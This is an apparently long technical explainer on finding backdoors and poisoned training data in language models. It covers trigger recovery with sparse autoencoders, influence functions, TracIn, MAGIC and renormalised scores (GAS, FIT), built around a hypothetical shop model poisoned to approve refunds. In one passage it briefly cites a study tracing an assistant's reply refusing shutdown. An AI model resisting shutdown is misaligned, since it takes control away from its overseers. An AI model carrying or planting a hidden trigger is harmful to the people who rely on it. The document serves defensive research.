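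Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify the idea that triggers a backdoor, starting from the reply it produces. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply in particular circumstances. One version replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to anything about fruit. The backdoors produced the fixed reply on at least 91% of prompts that should trigger them and at most 1% of other prompts.

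In their most successful method, the researchers start with ordinary prompts that don't contain the trigger. They search for a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations, that makes the model give the known reply. They build this vector from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into parts that people can often label, such as "fruit" or "snow". A penalty keeps the number of features small. The researchers then read the labels of the features with the largest weights. A simpler method calculates which features would make the reply more likely, without training a vector.

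Both methods identified fruit in the first model. The simpler one did so even when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer". In a second model, the trigger required both fruit and snow sports. The steering method found features for both at once, while the simpler method found snow first and fruit only after the researchers added snow to the prompts.

For the third model, one researcher chose the trigger and another had to find it, knowing only that the reply was "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions". The leading features included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions and the word "usher". The second researcher wrote prompts that mixed different features, checked which produced the reply, and correctly identified the trigger as astrology combined with prophetic language.

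The methods failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can't safely eat bananas. They then looked for features related to peanuts, starting from the model's warnings about bananas. The steering method found vectors that made the model give the warning, but none of their leading features were about peanuts. In another test, they started from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" and tried to recover the idea of Mars from the original Llama model. The steering method failed, and the simpler method found a Mars feature in only one of the three layers tested, among unrelated features such as clothing and punishment.

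The researchers call their successes weak evidence. The backdoors used fixed replies, which may be easier to trace than natural behaviour, and the replies were related to their triggers, whereas "Refund approved in full" does not mention bereavement. The failures may also be due to the tools. The autoencoder was trained on the original Llama model, so its features may not have suited the banana model. The researchers also searched for a warning in exact words that the model might not normally have used.

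Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that requires neither the reply nor a labelled set of features. They fine-tune a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. If none of these prompts is close to the trigger, the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and look for subjects on which the two models' activations still differ.

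For the Harry Potter backdoor, the difference on trigger prompts was about 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 for near misses. The researchers also ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored how close the relevant groups came to the top, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, it was only 0.40.

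The researchers deliberately included a few groups of test prompts that were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts. That is plausible for Harry Potter or bereavement, but much less so for "amber lattice nine".

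## How influence functions score training examples

Suppose the shop finds a backup of its 20,000 training emails and wants to know which of them caused the refund reply to a question about opening hours. An influence function can score every email for this reply without retraining the model 20,000 times.

### From an example's weight to the query

Training searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the *n* training examples. Koh and Liang give one example *z* a small extra weight ε:

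$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta) \right]$$

Here "arg min" means the value of θ that makes the expression in brackets as small as possible. Setting ε to 1/*n* has the same effect as adding a second copy of *z*, and setting it to −1/*n* removes *z* from the data.

At the lowest point, the gradient of the average loss is zero. The extra weight adds ε∇*L*(*z*) to this gradient, so the best parameters move until the total is zero again. A small move Δ changes the gradient of the average loss by *H*Δ, where *H* is the Hessian. Therefore *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*) = 0, which gives Δ = −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).

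It remains to work out what this move does to the query. For a language model, Grosse and colleagues use *f*(θ), the log-likelihood of the completion given its prompt. A small move Δ changes *f* by the dot product of ∇*f* and Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence score of example *z* for query *q*:

$$I(z,q) = -\,\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

From here on, a positive score means that extra weight on the example would make the query's completion more likely, and removing the example would make it less likely. Papers differ on the sign. Koh and Liang calculate the change in the query's loss, so helpful examples have negative scores in their formula.

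The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training examples constrain each parameter. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss has a curvature of 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. A gradient of the same size moves the second parameter 100 times as far, because the rest of the data hardly constrains it. In the shop's data, thousands of emails constrain how the model answers questions about delivery, but only 20 emails contain "amber lattice nine".

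Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then scored the training images for one test image of a 7, with and without the Hessian. Without it, every training 7 appeared helpful and every 1 harmful. The full formula showed that many of the 7s were harmful, because to the model they looked very different from the test image.

### A model with one parameter

As a simple example, suppose the model has a single parameter θ and the data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. Let the loss on a number *x* be ½(θ − *x*)². The average loss is lowest when θ equals the mean of the data, which is 4. The second derivative of each loss is 1, so *H* is 1.

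The gradient of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so θ would rise by 6 per unit of extra weight. Removing the 10 changes its weight by −1/4, so the formula predicts a shift of −1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the actual shift is −2.

The formula gives the wrong answer because removing the 10 also removes its share of the curvature. With three of the four losses left, the second derivative falls from 1 to 3/4, so the minimum moves further. Dividing −1.5 by 3/4 gives exactly −2. Koh and Liang's derivation drops this correction because it is negligible when ε is tiny, but here ε is −1/4. With 20,000 numbers instead of four, the same error would be only 0.005%. A language model's loss has a more complicated shape, so its influence scores have other errors too.

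Now take the number 9 as the query, with *f* = −½(9 − θ)². At θ = 4 the query's gradient is 5.

| Training number | Gradient of its loss | Influence score | Predicted change in *f* if removed | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −15 | +3.75 | +4.50 |
| 2 | 2 | −10 | +2.50 | +3.11 |
| 3 | 1 | −5 | +1.25 | +1.61 |
| 10 | −6 | +30 | −7.50 | −12.00 |

All the predictions are too small, but they have the right sign and the right order. The prediction for the 10 is off by 4.5. The underestimated shift in θ accounts for 2.5 of that, and the curvature of the query's loss accounts for the other 2.

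The four scores add up to zero because the gradients of the training examples cancel out at the lowest point of the training loss. If some emails make a reply more likely, others must make it less likely, so a negative score is not a sign that something is wrong with an example.

### Damping and iterative solvers

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, that is 10¹⁸ entries, or about two million terabytes at two bytes each. The computation needed to invert it grows as the cube of the number of parameters.

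The inverse may not exist. Large networks usually have directions in which the parameters can move without changing the loss, so the curvature there is zero. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, so the curvature in some directions may be negative. Koh and Liang therefore add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping. With λ = 0.01, a direction with zero curvature gets a multiplier of 1/0.01 = 100 instead of infinity, and a direction with a curvature of 1 is hardly affected. If λ is much larger than the real curvature, the ranking becomes the same as one based on a plain dot product of the two gradients.

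To avoid building the Hessian, Koh and Liang solve for the product *H*⁻¹∇*f* directly. They do this once per query and then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example. Their solver needs only products of the Hessian with a vector, each of which takes about as long as a gradient. It starts from *r*₀ = *v*, where *v* is the query's gradient, and repeats

$$r_j = v + (I - H)\,r_{j-1}$$

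where *I* is the identity matrix. If *v* is 1 and *H* is 0.5, the results are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the correct answer of 2. The loss has to be scaled so that no curvature is too large, or the numbers may grow instead of settling down.

In practice, the solver estimates *H* from a different training example at each step. On a digit classifier with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images, 5,000 steps repeated ten times gave accurate scores. Koh and Liang also tested a neural network with only 2,616 parameters that had not finished training, using λ = 0.01. The predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes measured after removing each image and training further. For large models, the solver may need thousands of steps, and it has to start again for every query.

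### EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues replaced the repeated solving with a compact approximation of the Hessian called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). They fit it once per model and use it for every query.

EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately, ignoring any curvature that links parameters in different layers. Within a layer, the gradient for one token is the product of the values coming into the layer and the gradients at its output. If these two are independent, the curvature can be described by two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block of the Hessian would have 16 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 17 million in total.

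The independence assumption isn't accurate, so EK-FAC corrects part of the error. It takes the main directions of curvature from the two small matrices but uses the data to measure the curvature along each direction. This requires storing one more number per weight. For the example layer, EK-FAC stores 21 million numbers, or 5.25 per weight.

Grosse and colleagues also redefined the score to estimate how a finished model would change if it were adjusted to fit one example slightly better, while keeping its weights and its outputs on the other data close to what they were. They don't claim that the score predicts the result of retraining, because training of large models stops before the loss reaches its minimum. They use a version of the Hessian that can't have negative curvature, and they leave the attention layers out of the calculation.

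They checked the scores against a direct calculation of this adjustment. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the iterative solver and far faster with several queries, and both were more accurate than a plain dot product of gradients. For one of the models tested, a language model with 810 million parameters, the training texts that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the query, while those that the dot product ranked highest had no noticeable connection to it.

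The method still has to compute the gradient of every training text. Searching an entire pretraining corpus would take as much compute as the pretraining itself. Grosse and colleagues tried scoring only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses influential texts that express a similar idea in different words. They also compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory at once, which let them compute each training gradient only once for all those queries.

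More recent figures suggest how much computing time a smaller organisation would need. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) needed 145 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor to score a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Processing gradients in batches at lower numerical precision made this about 2.5 times faster. When they also calculated the scores on a model with 160 million parameters, the time fell to 7.5 hours, and the scores still helped them find toxic text in the larger model's training data. The shop's 20,000 emails probably contain only a few million tokens.

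Leaving out attention saves some time but loses some accuracy. In a test on a very small language model, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports an accuracy score of 0.612 with attention and 0.523 without it. The paper describes this loss as acceptable for large models.

### Shorter gradients

TRAK (2023) and LoGra (2024) store a shortened gradient for each training example. They use random projection, which multiplies a long list of numbers by a random matrix to get a shorter list. The dot product of two shortened lists is close to that of the originals. For a model with a billion parameters, 20,000 full gradients would fill 40 terabytes at two bytes per number. Shortened to 4,096 numbers each, they would fill 0.16 gigabytes. The matrix that replaces the Hessian then has 4,096 rows and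 columns, which is small enough to invert directly.

Random projection adds noise. Two unrelated gradients should have a similarity of zero, but after they are shortened to 4,096 numbers, their similarity is typically about 1/64 above or below zero. TRAK reduces the noise in its scores by averaging over several trained models or checkpoints. According to *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), this requires a gradient for every training example and every query at each model or checkpoint. With ten checkpoints, the shop would need about 200,000 gradients.

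LoGra reduces the computation needed for the projection itself by shortening a layer's input values and output gradients before multiplying them, without ever building the full gradient. For the layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, shortening each to 64 numbers gives a gradient of 4,096 entries instead of 4 million.

### Adding up checkpoints

TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training process. Each time the model trains on an example, its parameters move a small step, and the loss on the query rises or falls slightly. Garima and colleagues estimate the change from the two gradients and add up the results at *k* saved checkpoints:

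$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(\theta_i, z)\cdot\nabla L(\theta_i, q)$$

where θᵢ stands for the parameters at checkpoint *i* and ηᵢ for the learning rate. Suppose that at an early checkpoint the gradients are (2, 1) for an email and (3, −1) for the query, and the learning rate is 0.1. The dot product is 5, so training on the email lowers the query's loss by about 0.5. If both gradients are a tenth as large at a later checkpoint, that checkpoint adds only 0.005.

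A positive score again means that the example makes the completion more likely. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. If they trained a model on one example at a time and measured every step exactly, the scores would add up to the total fall in the query's loss. For a refund reply whose loss fell from 16 bits to 4, the total would be 12 bits, whereas the scores in the one-parameter model added up to zero.

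The two methods therefore measure different things. If the shop removes one of the 20 refund records, the model will still learn the same reply from the other 19, so the effect of removing one may be close to zero. TracIn scores each record by what it contributed during training, which Garima and colleagues consider better for data with many copies or near-copies.

The choice of checkpoints also affects the scores. On a digit classifier, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final one, because the gradients were small by the end. Yet *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers often use only the final checkpoint to save time. It also notes that unusual examples with very large gradients can score too high.

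*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that step-by-step scores almost always differ between two identical records, because the model trains on them at different times. The checkpoint version gives them the same score, however many checkpoints it uses. This is fairer, but it can't show that one record had more effect because it came late in training.

### Differentiating through training

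TracIn also leaves out a training example's indirect effects on later training steps. An email in the hundredth batch changes the parameters slightly, which changes the gradients of every later batch. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, includes these effects. It gives each training example a weight of 1 and differentiates through the entire training run to calculate the derivative of the final query with respect to each weight.

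The calculation starts with the gradient of the query at the final parameters. It loads the last training step and computes how much each example in that step's batch affected the query, and how much the query depended on the parameters before the step. It then repeats this for each earlier step, back to the start of training. An example's score is the sum of its contributions. Saving the model after every step would take too much storage, so the method saves a few states and recomputes the others as needed.

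For each query, MAGIC takes about three to five times as long as training the model. For a small image classifier, one query took 15 minutes on a single Nvidia A100 processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But the running time of TRAK and EK-FAC hardly rises with more queries, whereas MAGIC would take as long as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs to handle 1,000 queries.

MAGIC also fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. Two models trained on the same emails in different orders will differ slightly, and no score based on the emails alone can predict that difference. Fixing the order lets the scores describe the particular model the shop wants to know about.

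Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by fine-tuning Gemma-2B without random sets of 1% of the training data and comparing the results with the sum of the removed examples' scores. The correlation was 0.97 for MAGIC, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate as they removed more data. Its derivative is exact, but it still assumes that removing an example has the same effect per unit of weight as a tiny change in that example's weight. In the one-parameter model, it would also predict −1.5 instead of −2.

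The method works only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which tests the method on models learning mathematics, also finds that whether the scores are valid depends on the recipe. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but the scores then exclude any data used in those steps.

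*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reduce the compute needed for large numbers of queries. One backward pass can score a weighted sum of queries as easily as a single query. If the shop has 200 bad replies but only enough compute for 20 backward passes, it can run each pass on a different weighted sum of the replies, follow each with a forward pass, and use the results to estimate the scores for each reply.

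This works best when the replies have similar causes. If one reply has scores of 3 and 1 for two emails and another has 3.2 and 0.9, a single pass on their sum gives nearly the right ranking for both. If the second reply instead has scores of 1 and 3, the sums are 4 and 4, so the estimated scores for each reply are 2 and 2. The shop then needs a second pass on a different combination to tell the replies apart.

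Chen and colleagues offer two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE is designed to recover the scores themselves and prioritizes replies with large scores, while SPELL is designed to predict the effects of removing data and treats all replies equally. Each did better at its own task than the alternatives in tests on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters. The researchers have not yet shown that this holds for models the size of commercial assistants.

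| Method | What it stores | Main cost | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative solver | One list per query, as long as the list of parameters | Up to thousands of Hessian products per query, plus a gradient for every example | The shift in the best parameters, with damping |
| EK-FAC | A compact curvature matrix for each layer | One fit per model, plus a gradient for every example | A small adjustment to the finished model |
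| TRAK and LoGra | A short gradient for every example | A gradient for every example, at several checkpoints for TRAK | The influence formula in fewer dimensions |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints | A gradient for every example at each checkpoint | The fall in the query's loss during training |
| MAGIC | Some training states and the order of the data | Three to five times the cost of training, per query | The exact derivative for one training run |

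### Self-influence and memorisation

Before the employee saw the refund reply, the shop had no query. It could still have used each training email as its own query. The resulting score, self-influence, estimates how much worse the model would predict an example if it had not trained on it. Since *f* is now the example's own loss with the sign reversed, the formula becomes

$$I(z,z) = \nabla_\theta L(z)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

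For the training examples 1, 2, 3 and 10, the self-influence scores are 9, 4, 1 and 36, respectively. Dividing 36 by the number of examples, four, gives a predicted rise of 9 in the loss on 10 when we remove that example. The actual rise is 14.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) define memorisation by the same comparison, but they measure it by retraining. For an example with input *x* and label *y*,

$$\text{memorisation} = P[\text{model gives } y \mid \text{trained with the example}] - P[\text{model gives } y \mid \text{trained without it}]$$

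Suppose that 95 of 100 models trained with Ines Harrow's record produce her code, but only 1 of 100 trained without it does. The memorisation score is the difference between the two shares, 0.94. For an ordinary question about delivery, the figures might be 95 and 94, giving a score of 0.01, because models can learn the same answer from the other emails. Self-influence estimates this kind of difference from a single model, using the log-likelihood instead of the share of correct answers.

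An example has high self-influence if the model predicts it poorly, which makes its gradient large, or if few other examples constrain the parameters it affects. An honest refund email with the wrong reply attached meets the first condition because the model learns the opposite from the other emails. The record with the customer's account code meets the second because no other record contains that code. A poisoned record can meet both, since it pairs a rare phrase with a reply that doesn't fit the request. The formula doesn't account for the writer's intent, so all three can rank near the top of the same list.

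Koh and Liang used self-influence to find wrong labels in a spam filter's training data. They reversed the labels of 10% of 4,147 training emails, then simulated a person checking the emails in order of self-influence. Checking in that order found the wrong labels sooner than checking at random or starting with the emails that had the highest loss.

Garima and colleagues ran a similar test on 50,000 images, 10% of them deliberately mislabelled. The first 10,000 images in TracIn's ranking included more than 80% of the mislabelled ones, compared with less than half for the two earlier methods. Up to 6,000 of TracIn's first 10,000 images still had correct labels. Influence functions require a Hessian, which would have taken too much computation for the whole network, so the researchers used only the last layer for all three methods.

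Such a search might miss the shop's 20 refund records. Each has 19 near-copies, so removing one would barely worsen the model's predictions for the others. By the end of training, the model may also predict the refund reply so confidently that the records' gradients are almost zero. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) rescales the scores to correct for the small gradients.

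### What the analyst sees

When the shop uses the refund reply as the query, it gets a ranked list of its 20,000 emails, most with scores close to zero.

The sign of a score depends on which answer the analyst chooses as the query. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed most of the children from the training data, leaving three who had returned and one who had not, and the model then misclassified other children. When the query was the correct answer for one of these misclassified children, the training child who had not returned had a large positive score and the three who had returned had large negative ones. The signs would have been reversed if the query had been the model's wrong answer. Either way, the four children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patients. The problem was not apparent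 from the model's coefficients, because 14 of its 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child.

For language models, the list can be harder to interpret. Grosse and colleagues ranked training texts by their influence on a reply in which an AI assistant refused to be shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 texts shared short strings with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer talks to crew members who are about to leave it.

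Grosse and colleagues report scores on a scale where 1 means that adding another copy of a training text would raise the log-likelihood of the model's whole reply by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. No text reached 1 for any of the eight queries they plotted, and few scored above 0.1, which corresponds to an increase in probability of about 11%. They conclude that the model learned these replies from many texts rather than one or a few.

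In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts still accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The highest scores roughly followed a power law, in which very high scores are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. This affects how to interpret scores converted to standard deviations from the average, as in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020). A score five standard deviations above the average would be extraordinary under a bell curve, but a list of several thousand ordinary texts could easily contain one.

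The analyst can also divide a text's score among its tokens, because the training loss is a sum over tokens. Coalson and colleagues do this to find a few toxic words in a long, otherwise harmless document. In the shop's data, the score should come mainly from the reply, since the loss doesn't include the customer's email. The highlighted position is usually one token too early, because the model predicts each token at the position before it.

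Grosse and colleagues found that texts that got their score from very few tokens often seemed irrelevant to the query, and they left most of these texts out of their results. Their cut-off excludes a text if two tokens share all its influence equally, but keeps it if three do. They don't know whether these texts reflect an error in the method or a real effect. The shop shouldn't use this filter without reading what it removes, because a poisoned record could get most of its score from the single word "Refund".

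The spread of scores across the list may also help reveal an attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that an attacker who can add only a few records must make each one very influential, so the reply the attacker wants will have an unusual number of training examples with very high scores. An ordinary reply tends to have many weak influences and few strong ones. The shop would expect scores to fall gradually for a question about delivery times, but for the refund reply it might find about 20 emails scoring well above the rest.

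## Tracing a bad prediction to the poisoned examples

If the shop uses ordinary influence scores, those 20 records may not score high. As with self-influence, the model may predict the refund reply so confidently by the end of training that the records' gradients are almost zero, and an influence score shrinks with the gradient. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty, and it can put the records most responsible for a backdoor far down the list.

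### Why well-learned poison scores low

Without the Hessian, the influence of an email *z* on a query *q* is the dot product of their gradients, which we can also write as

$$\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(q) = \|\nabla L(z)\|\;\|\nabla L(q)\|\,\cos\varphi$$

The double bars stand for a gradient's length, or norm, and φ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the query's gradient has a norm of 1 and the shop compares two emails.

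| Training email | Gradient norm | Cosine with the query | Score | Score divided by the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned refund record | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 0.95 |
| Honest email | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The honest email scores more than 50 times higher, although its gradient is only weakly related to the refund reply. Dividing each score by the norm of that training example's gradient reverses the order.

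The poisoned record's gradient is short because the gradient tends to shrink as the loss falls. For a simple classifier with one output *a*, which it converts into a probability *p* for the correct label, the gradient of the loss is (*p* − 1)∇*a*. When *p* is 0.5, the factor in brackets has a size of 0.5. When *p* is 0.999, it has a size of 0.001, so the example's gradient is 500 times shorter if ∇*a* stays the same. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that for models with one output and the usual kinds of loss, a lower loss always makes this factor smaller. With several classes there are exceptions, but the pattern generally holds.

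Adding the Hessian doesn't solve the problem, because halving an example's gradient still halves its score. TracIn does better because it includes checkpoints from early in training, when the loss on the poisoned examples may still be high. But models tend to learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, so few checkpoints may come from before that loss drops.

A low score for one refund record isn't exactly an error, since the model would still learn the reply from the other 19. But the shop wants to find all the records that together produce the reply, and scoring them one at a time can miss a group of records that have the same effect.

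Ordinary scores work better when the bad examples conflict with the rest of the data, because the model then keeps predicting them poorly. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), researchers gave some training images the wrong labels and looked for the causes of individual mistakes. For one misclassified handwritten digit, all ten of the most harmful training images had wrong labels. For a chest X-ray, only three of the top ten did, and some of the others had odd patterns or artefacts.

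Contrary to Hammoudeh and Lowd, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which defends models that summarise documents, assumes that poisoned examples have unusually high influence scores because learning them requires large changes to the parameters. That may be true while the model is learning them, but not necessarily afterwards. The method also averages each example's influence over 1,000 clean documents. The refund records hardly affect replies to ordinary emails, so a similar average would probably give them low scores even if their gradients were large.

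### Comparing directions instead of sizes

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to divide every gradient by its own norm, which they call renormalisation. They apply it to several influence methods. The most successful version starts from the checkpoint form of TracIn, which they call TracInCP to distinguish it from the step-by-step form. They call the result gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS. Leaving out a constant, it is

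$$\text{GAS}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \frac{\nabla L(\theta_i,z)}{\|\nabla L(\theta_i,z)\|}\cdot\frac{\nabla L(\theta_i,q)}{\|\nabla L(\theta_i,q)\|}$$

Each term is the cosine from the example above, multiplied by the learning rate at that checkpoint. Dividing by the norm of the query's gradient doesn't change the ranking at a single checkpoint, but it can change the ranking when terms from several checkpoints are added. The query's gradient tends to be longest early in training, or whenever the model still gives a higher probability to a different answer. Without the division, one such checkpoint could determine most of the score.

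To test this, Hammoudeh and Lowd designed a task that should have been easy. They trained image classifiers on 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labelled "aeroplane". Classifiers trained on the photographs alone assigned handwritten digits to the two classes about equally often, while those trained on the zeros as well labelled every new zero an aeroplane. An influence method should therefore rank the 150 zeros above the photographs when the query is a new zero.

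The researchers measured the rankings by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of examples so far that are poisoned, and recall is the share of all poisoned examples found so far. A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, and a random one scores roughly the poisoned share of the data, here 0.015. If 20 honest emails ranked above the shop's 20 refund records, the AUPRC would be about 0.32.

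| Method | Ordinary score | Renormalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Representer points, which use only the last layer | 0.030 | 0.778 |
| Influence functions | 0.029 | 0.215 |
| TracIn, step by step | 0.140 | 0.617 |
| TracInCP | 0.309 | 0.977 (GAS) |

Ordinary influence functions did little better than chance. They ranked photographs of frogs highest, although the classifier had called the zero an aeroplane. The training losses fit the explanation, since the zeros' losses were usually several orders of magnitude lower than those of the photographs. TracInCP's results also varied widely across the 30 classifiers, while those for GAS were almost identical.

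Renormalisation improved influence functions much less than it improved the other methods, possibly because a few layers can dominate a gradient even after renormalisation. In another experiment, a network's first and last layers had 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's norm for the affected image. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also tested GAS-L, which divides each layer's gradient by its own norm.

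### Four attacks with a known target

The researchers then tested the methods on four published attacks. Their query for each attack was an input they already knew the poisoned model got wrong.

The speech attack adds a short burst of noise to the start of a recording, which makes the model classify the spoken digit as the next one, such as "four" as "five". The image backdoor uses changed pixels or a faint pattern as its trigger. The other two attacks have no trigger, and each targets a single input that the attacker leaves unchanged. The text attack uses 50 altered phrases to make a model misclassify the sentiment of one chosen film review. For the review "a delightful coming-of-age story", one of the poisoned phrases was "a wonderful comesowdergo-age tale". The image poisoning attack uses 50 slightly altered but correctly labeled images to make the model misclassify one particular image.

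The table gives the average AUPRC for each attack.

| Attack | Poisoned examples | Influence functions | TracInCP | GAS | GAS-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 21–28, with 3,000 clean | 0.700 | 0.643 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
| Image backdoor | 150 of 10,000 | 0.091 | 0.519 | 0.915 | 0.946 |
| Text poisoning | 50, with 67,349 clean | 0.005 | 0.316 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Image poisoning | 50 of 25,000 | 0.096 | 0.495 | 0.906 | 0.857 |

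The text attack is closest to the shop's problem. Fewer than one phrase in 1,000 was poisoned, an even lower share than the shop's. GAS ranked nearly all of the poisoned phrases first, while influence functions were almost useless.

The shop may have kept only the finished model, and GAS scores lower without checkpoints from earlier in training. On four of the film reviews, it scored at least 0.998 with checkpoints from throughout training, but between 0.89 and 0.99 with only the final one. The drop was larger for image poisoning, from 0.89–0.96 to 0.60–0.84. The poisoned images in that attack differ from one another, so they may have their greatest effect at different stages of training.

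### Finding the target

These tests all start with a known bad prediction, but Hammoudeh and Lowd also developed a procedure, FIT, for finding one. It relies on their argument that an attack's target has an unusual number of very influential training examples.

Suppose the shop has logged 500 recent emails and the model's replies to them. Using FIT, it would treat each reply as a query and calculate its GAS scores for all 20,000 training emails. It would then convert each score *v* into an anomaly score:

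$$\sigma = \frac{v - \text{median}}{Q}$$

*Q* measures how far apart the scores for that reply typically are. To calculate it, the shop takes the differences between all pairs of scores, finds the value that about a quarter of them fall below, and multiplies that value by 2.22. If the scores follow a bell curve, *Q* is about equal to their standard deviation.

The median and *Q* are more reliable than the mean and standard deviation because a few extreme values hardly affect them. Suppose 19,980 scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 around zero, and the 20 refund records each score 0.9. Including those 20 records roughly triples the standard deviation, to 0.03, so each of them would be about 30 standard deviations from the mean instead of 90.

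Next, the shop ranks the 500 replies by how heavy their upper tails are. FIT measures this by the κth-highest anomaly score, where the user chooses κ. With κ = 10, a single odd training email can't make a reply look suspicious, because nine others would have to score at least as high. If the scores for a question about delivery followed a bell curve, the tenth-highest of 20,000 would be about 3.3, compared with 90 for the refund reply in the example above. The shop should compare replies with one another rather than with a fixed limit, because the normal shape of the tail depends on the model and the data.

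The choice of κ sets a rough lower limit on the size of attack that FIT can find. If the contractor had planted only six records, the tenth-highest score would belong to a clean email. FIT can also miss very large attacks, because poisoned examples that make up 10% of the data are too common to count as outliers.

In the experiments, FIT found the targets of both backdoors and the text attack almost perfectly. It was less reliable for image poisoning, where its average AUPRC ranged from 0.76 to 0.86 across sets of runs. Each run had one target among 451 images, so the AUPRC for a run is 1 divided by the target's rank. An average in this range means the target usually ranked first or close to it.

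However, the researchers always included at least one target among the inputs they examined. In the speech test, 10 of the 230 recordings contained the trigger. If none of the shop's 500 logged emails contains "amber lattice nine", there is no target for FIT to find.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense*, developed an approach that may avoid this requirement. They look at how each training example affects the model's parameters, rather than a particular output, and search for poisoned examples that form a separate group. Earlier methods look for a similar separation in the model's internal representations of the examples, but recent attacks can make poisoned and clean examples look alike there. Across three data sets and eight attacks, the average attack success rate was 3.8% with Liu and colleagues' approach and 47.2% with internal representations.

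### Removing examples until the prediction changes

Once FIT has flagged a target, it removes the training examples whose anomaly scores exceed a threshold and retrains the model from its original starting point. If the prediction hasn't changed, it calculates the scores again and removes more examples. In the text experiments, the threshold started at 4 and fell by 0.5 after each round. A high starting threshold removes fewer clean examples but may require more rounds of retraining.

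| Attack | Poisoned examples removed | Clean examples removed | Change in accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 98.4% | 0.07% | None |
| Image backdoor | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 points |
| Text poisoning | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 points |
| Image poisoning | 65.1% | 0.02% | None |

These figures are for GAS and a randomly chosen known target. In the text attack, the procedure removed nearly all of the 50 poisoned phrases and only about 13 of the 67,349 clean ones.

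The procedure removes examples until the target's prediction changes, so the attack always fails on the target afterwards. The results on other inputs with the trigger are better evidence. On these, the speech attack's success rate fell from 100% to 4.7%, and the image backdoor's fell from 90.5% to 11.9%. The researchers had used only one target each time, so the removals had disabled most of the backdoor and not just corrected one prediction.

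With image poisoning, about a third of the poisoned examples were still in the data when the prediction changed. The procedure stops at that point and leaves them in. If the shop removed only 13 of its 20 refund records, the reply to that one email might be normal, but a different email with the same phrase might still get a refund.

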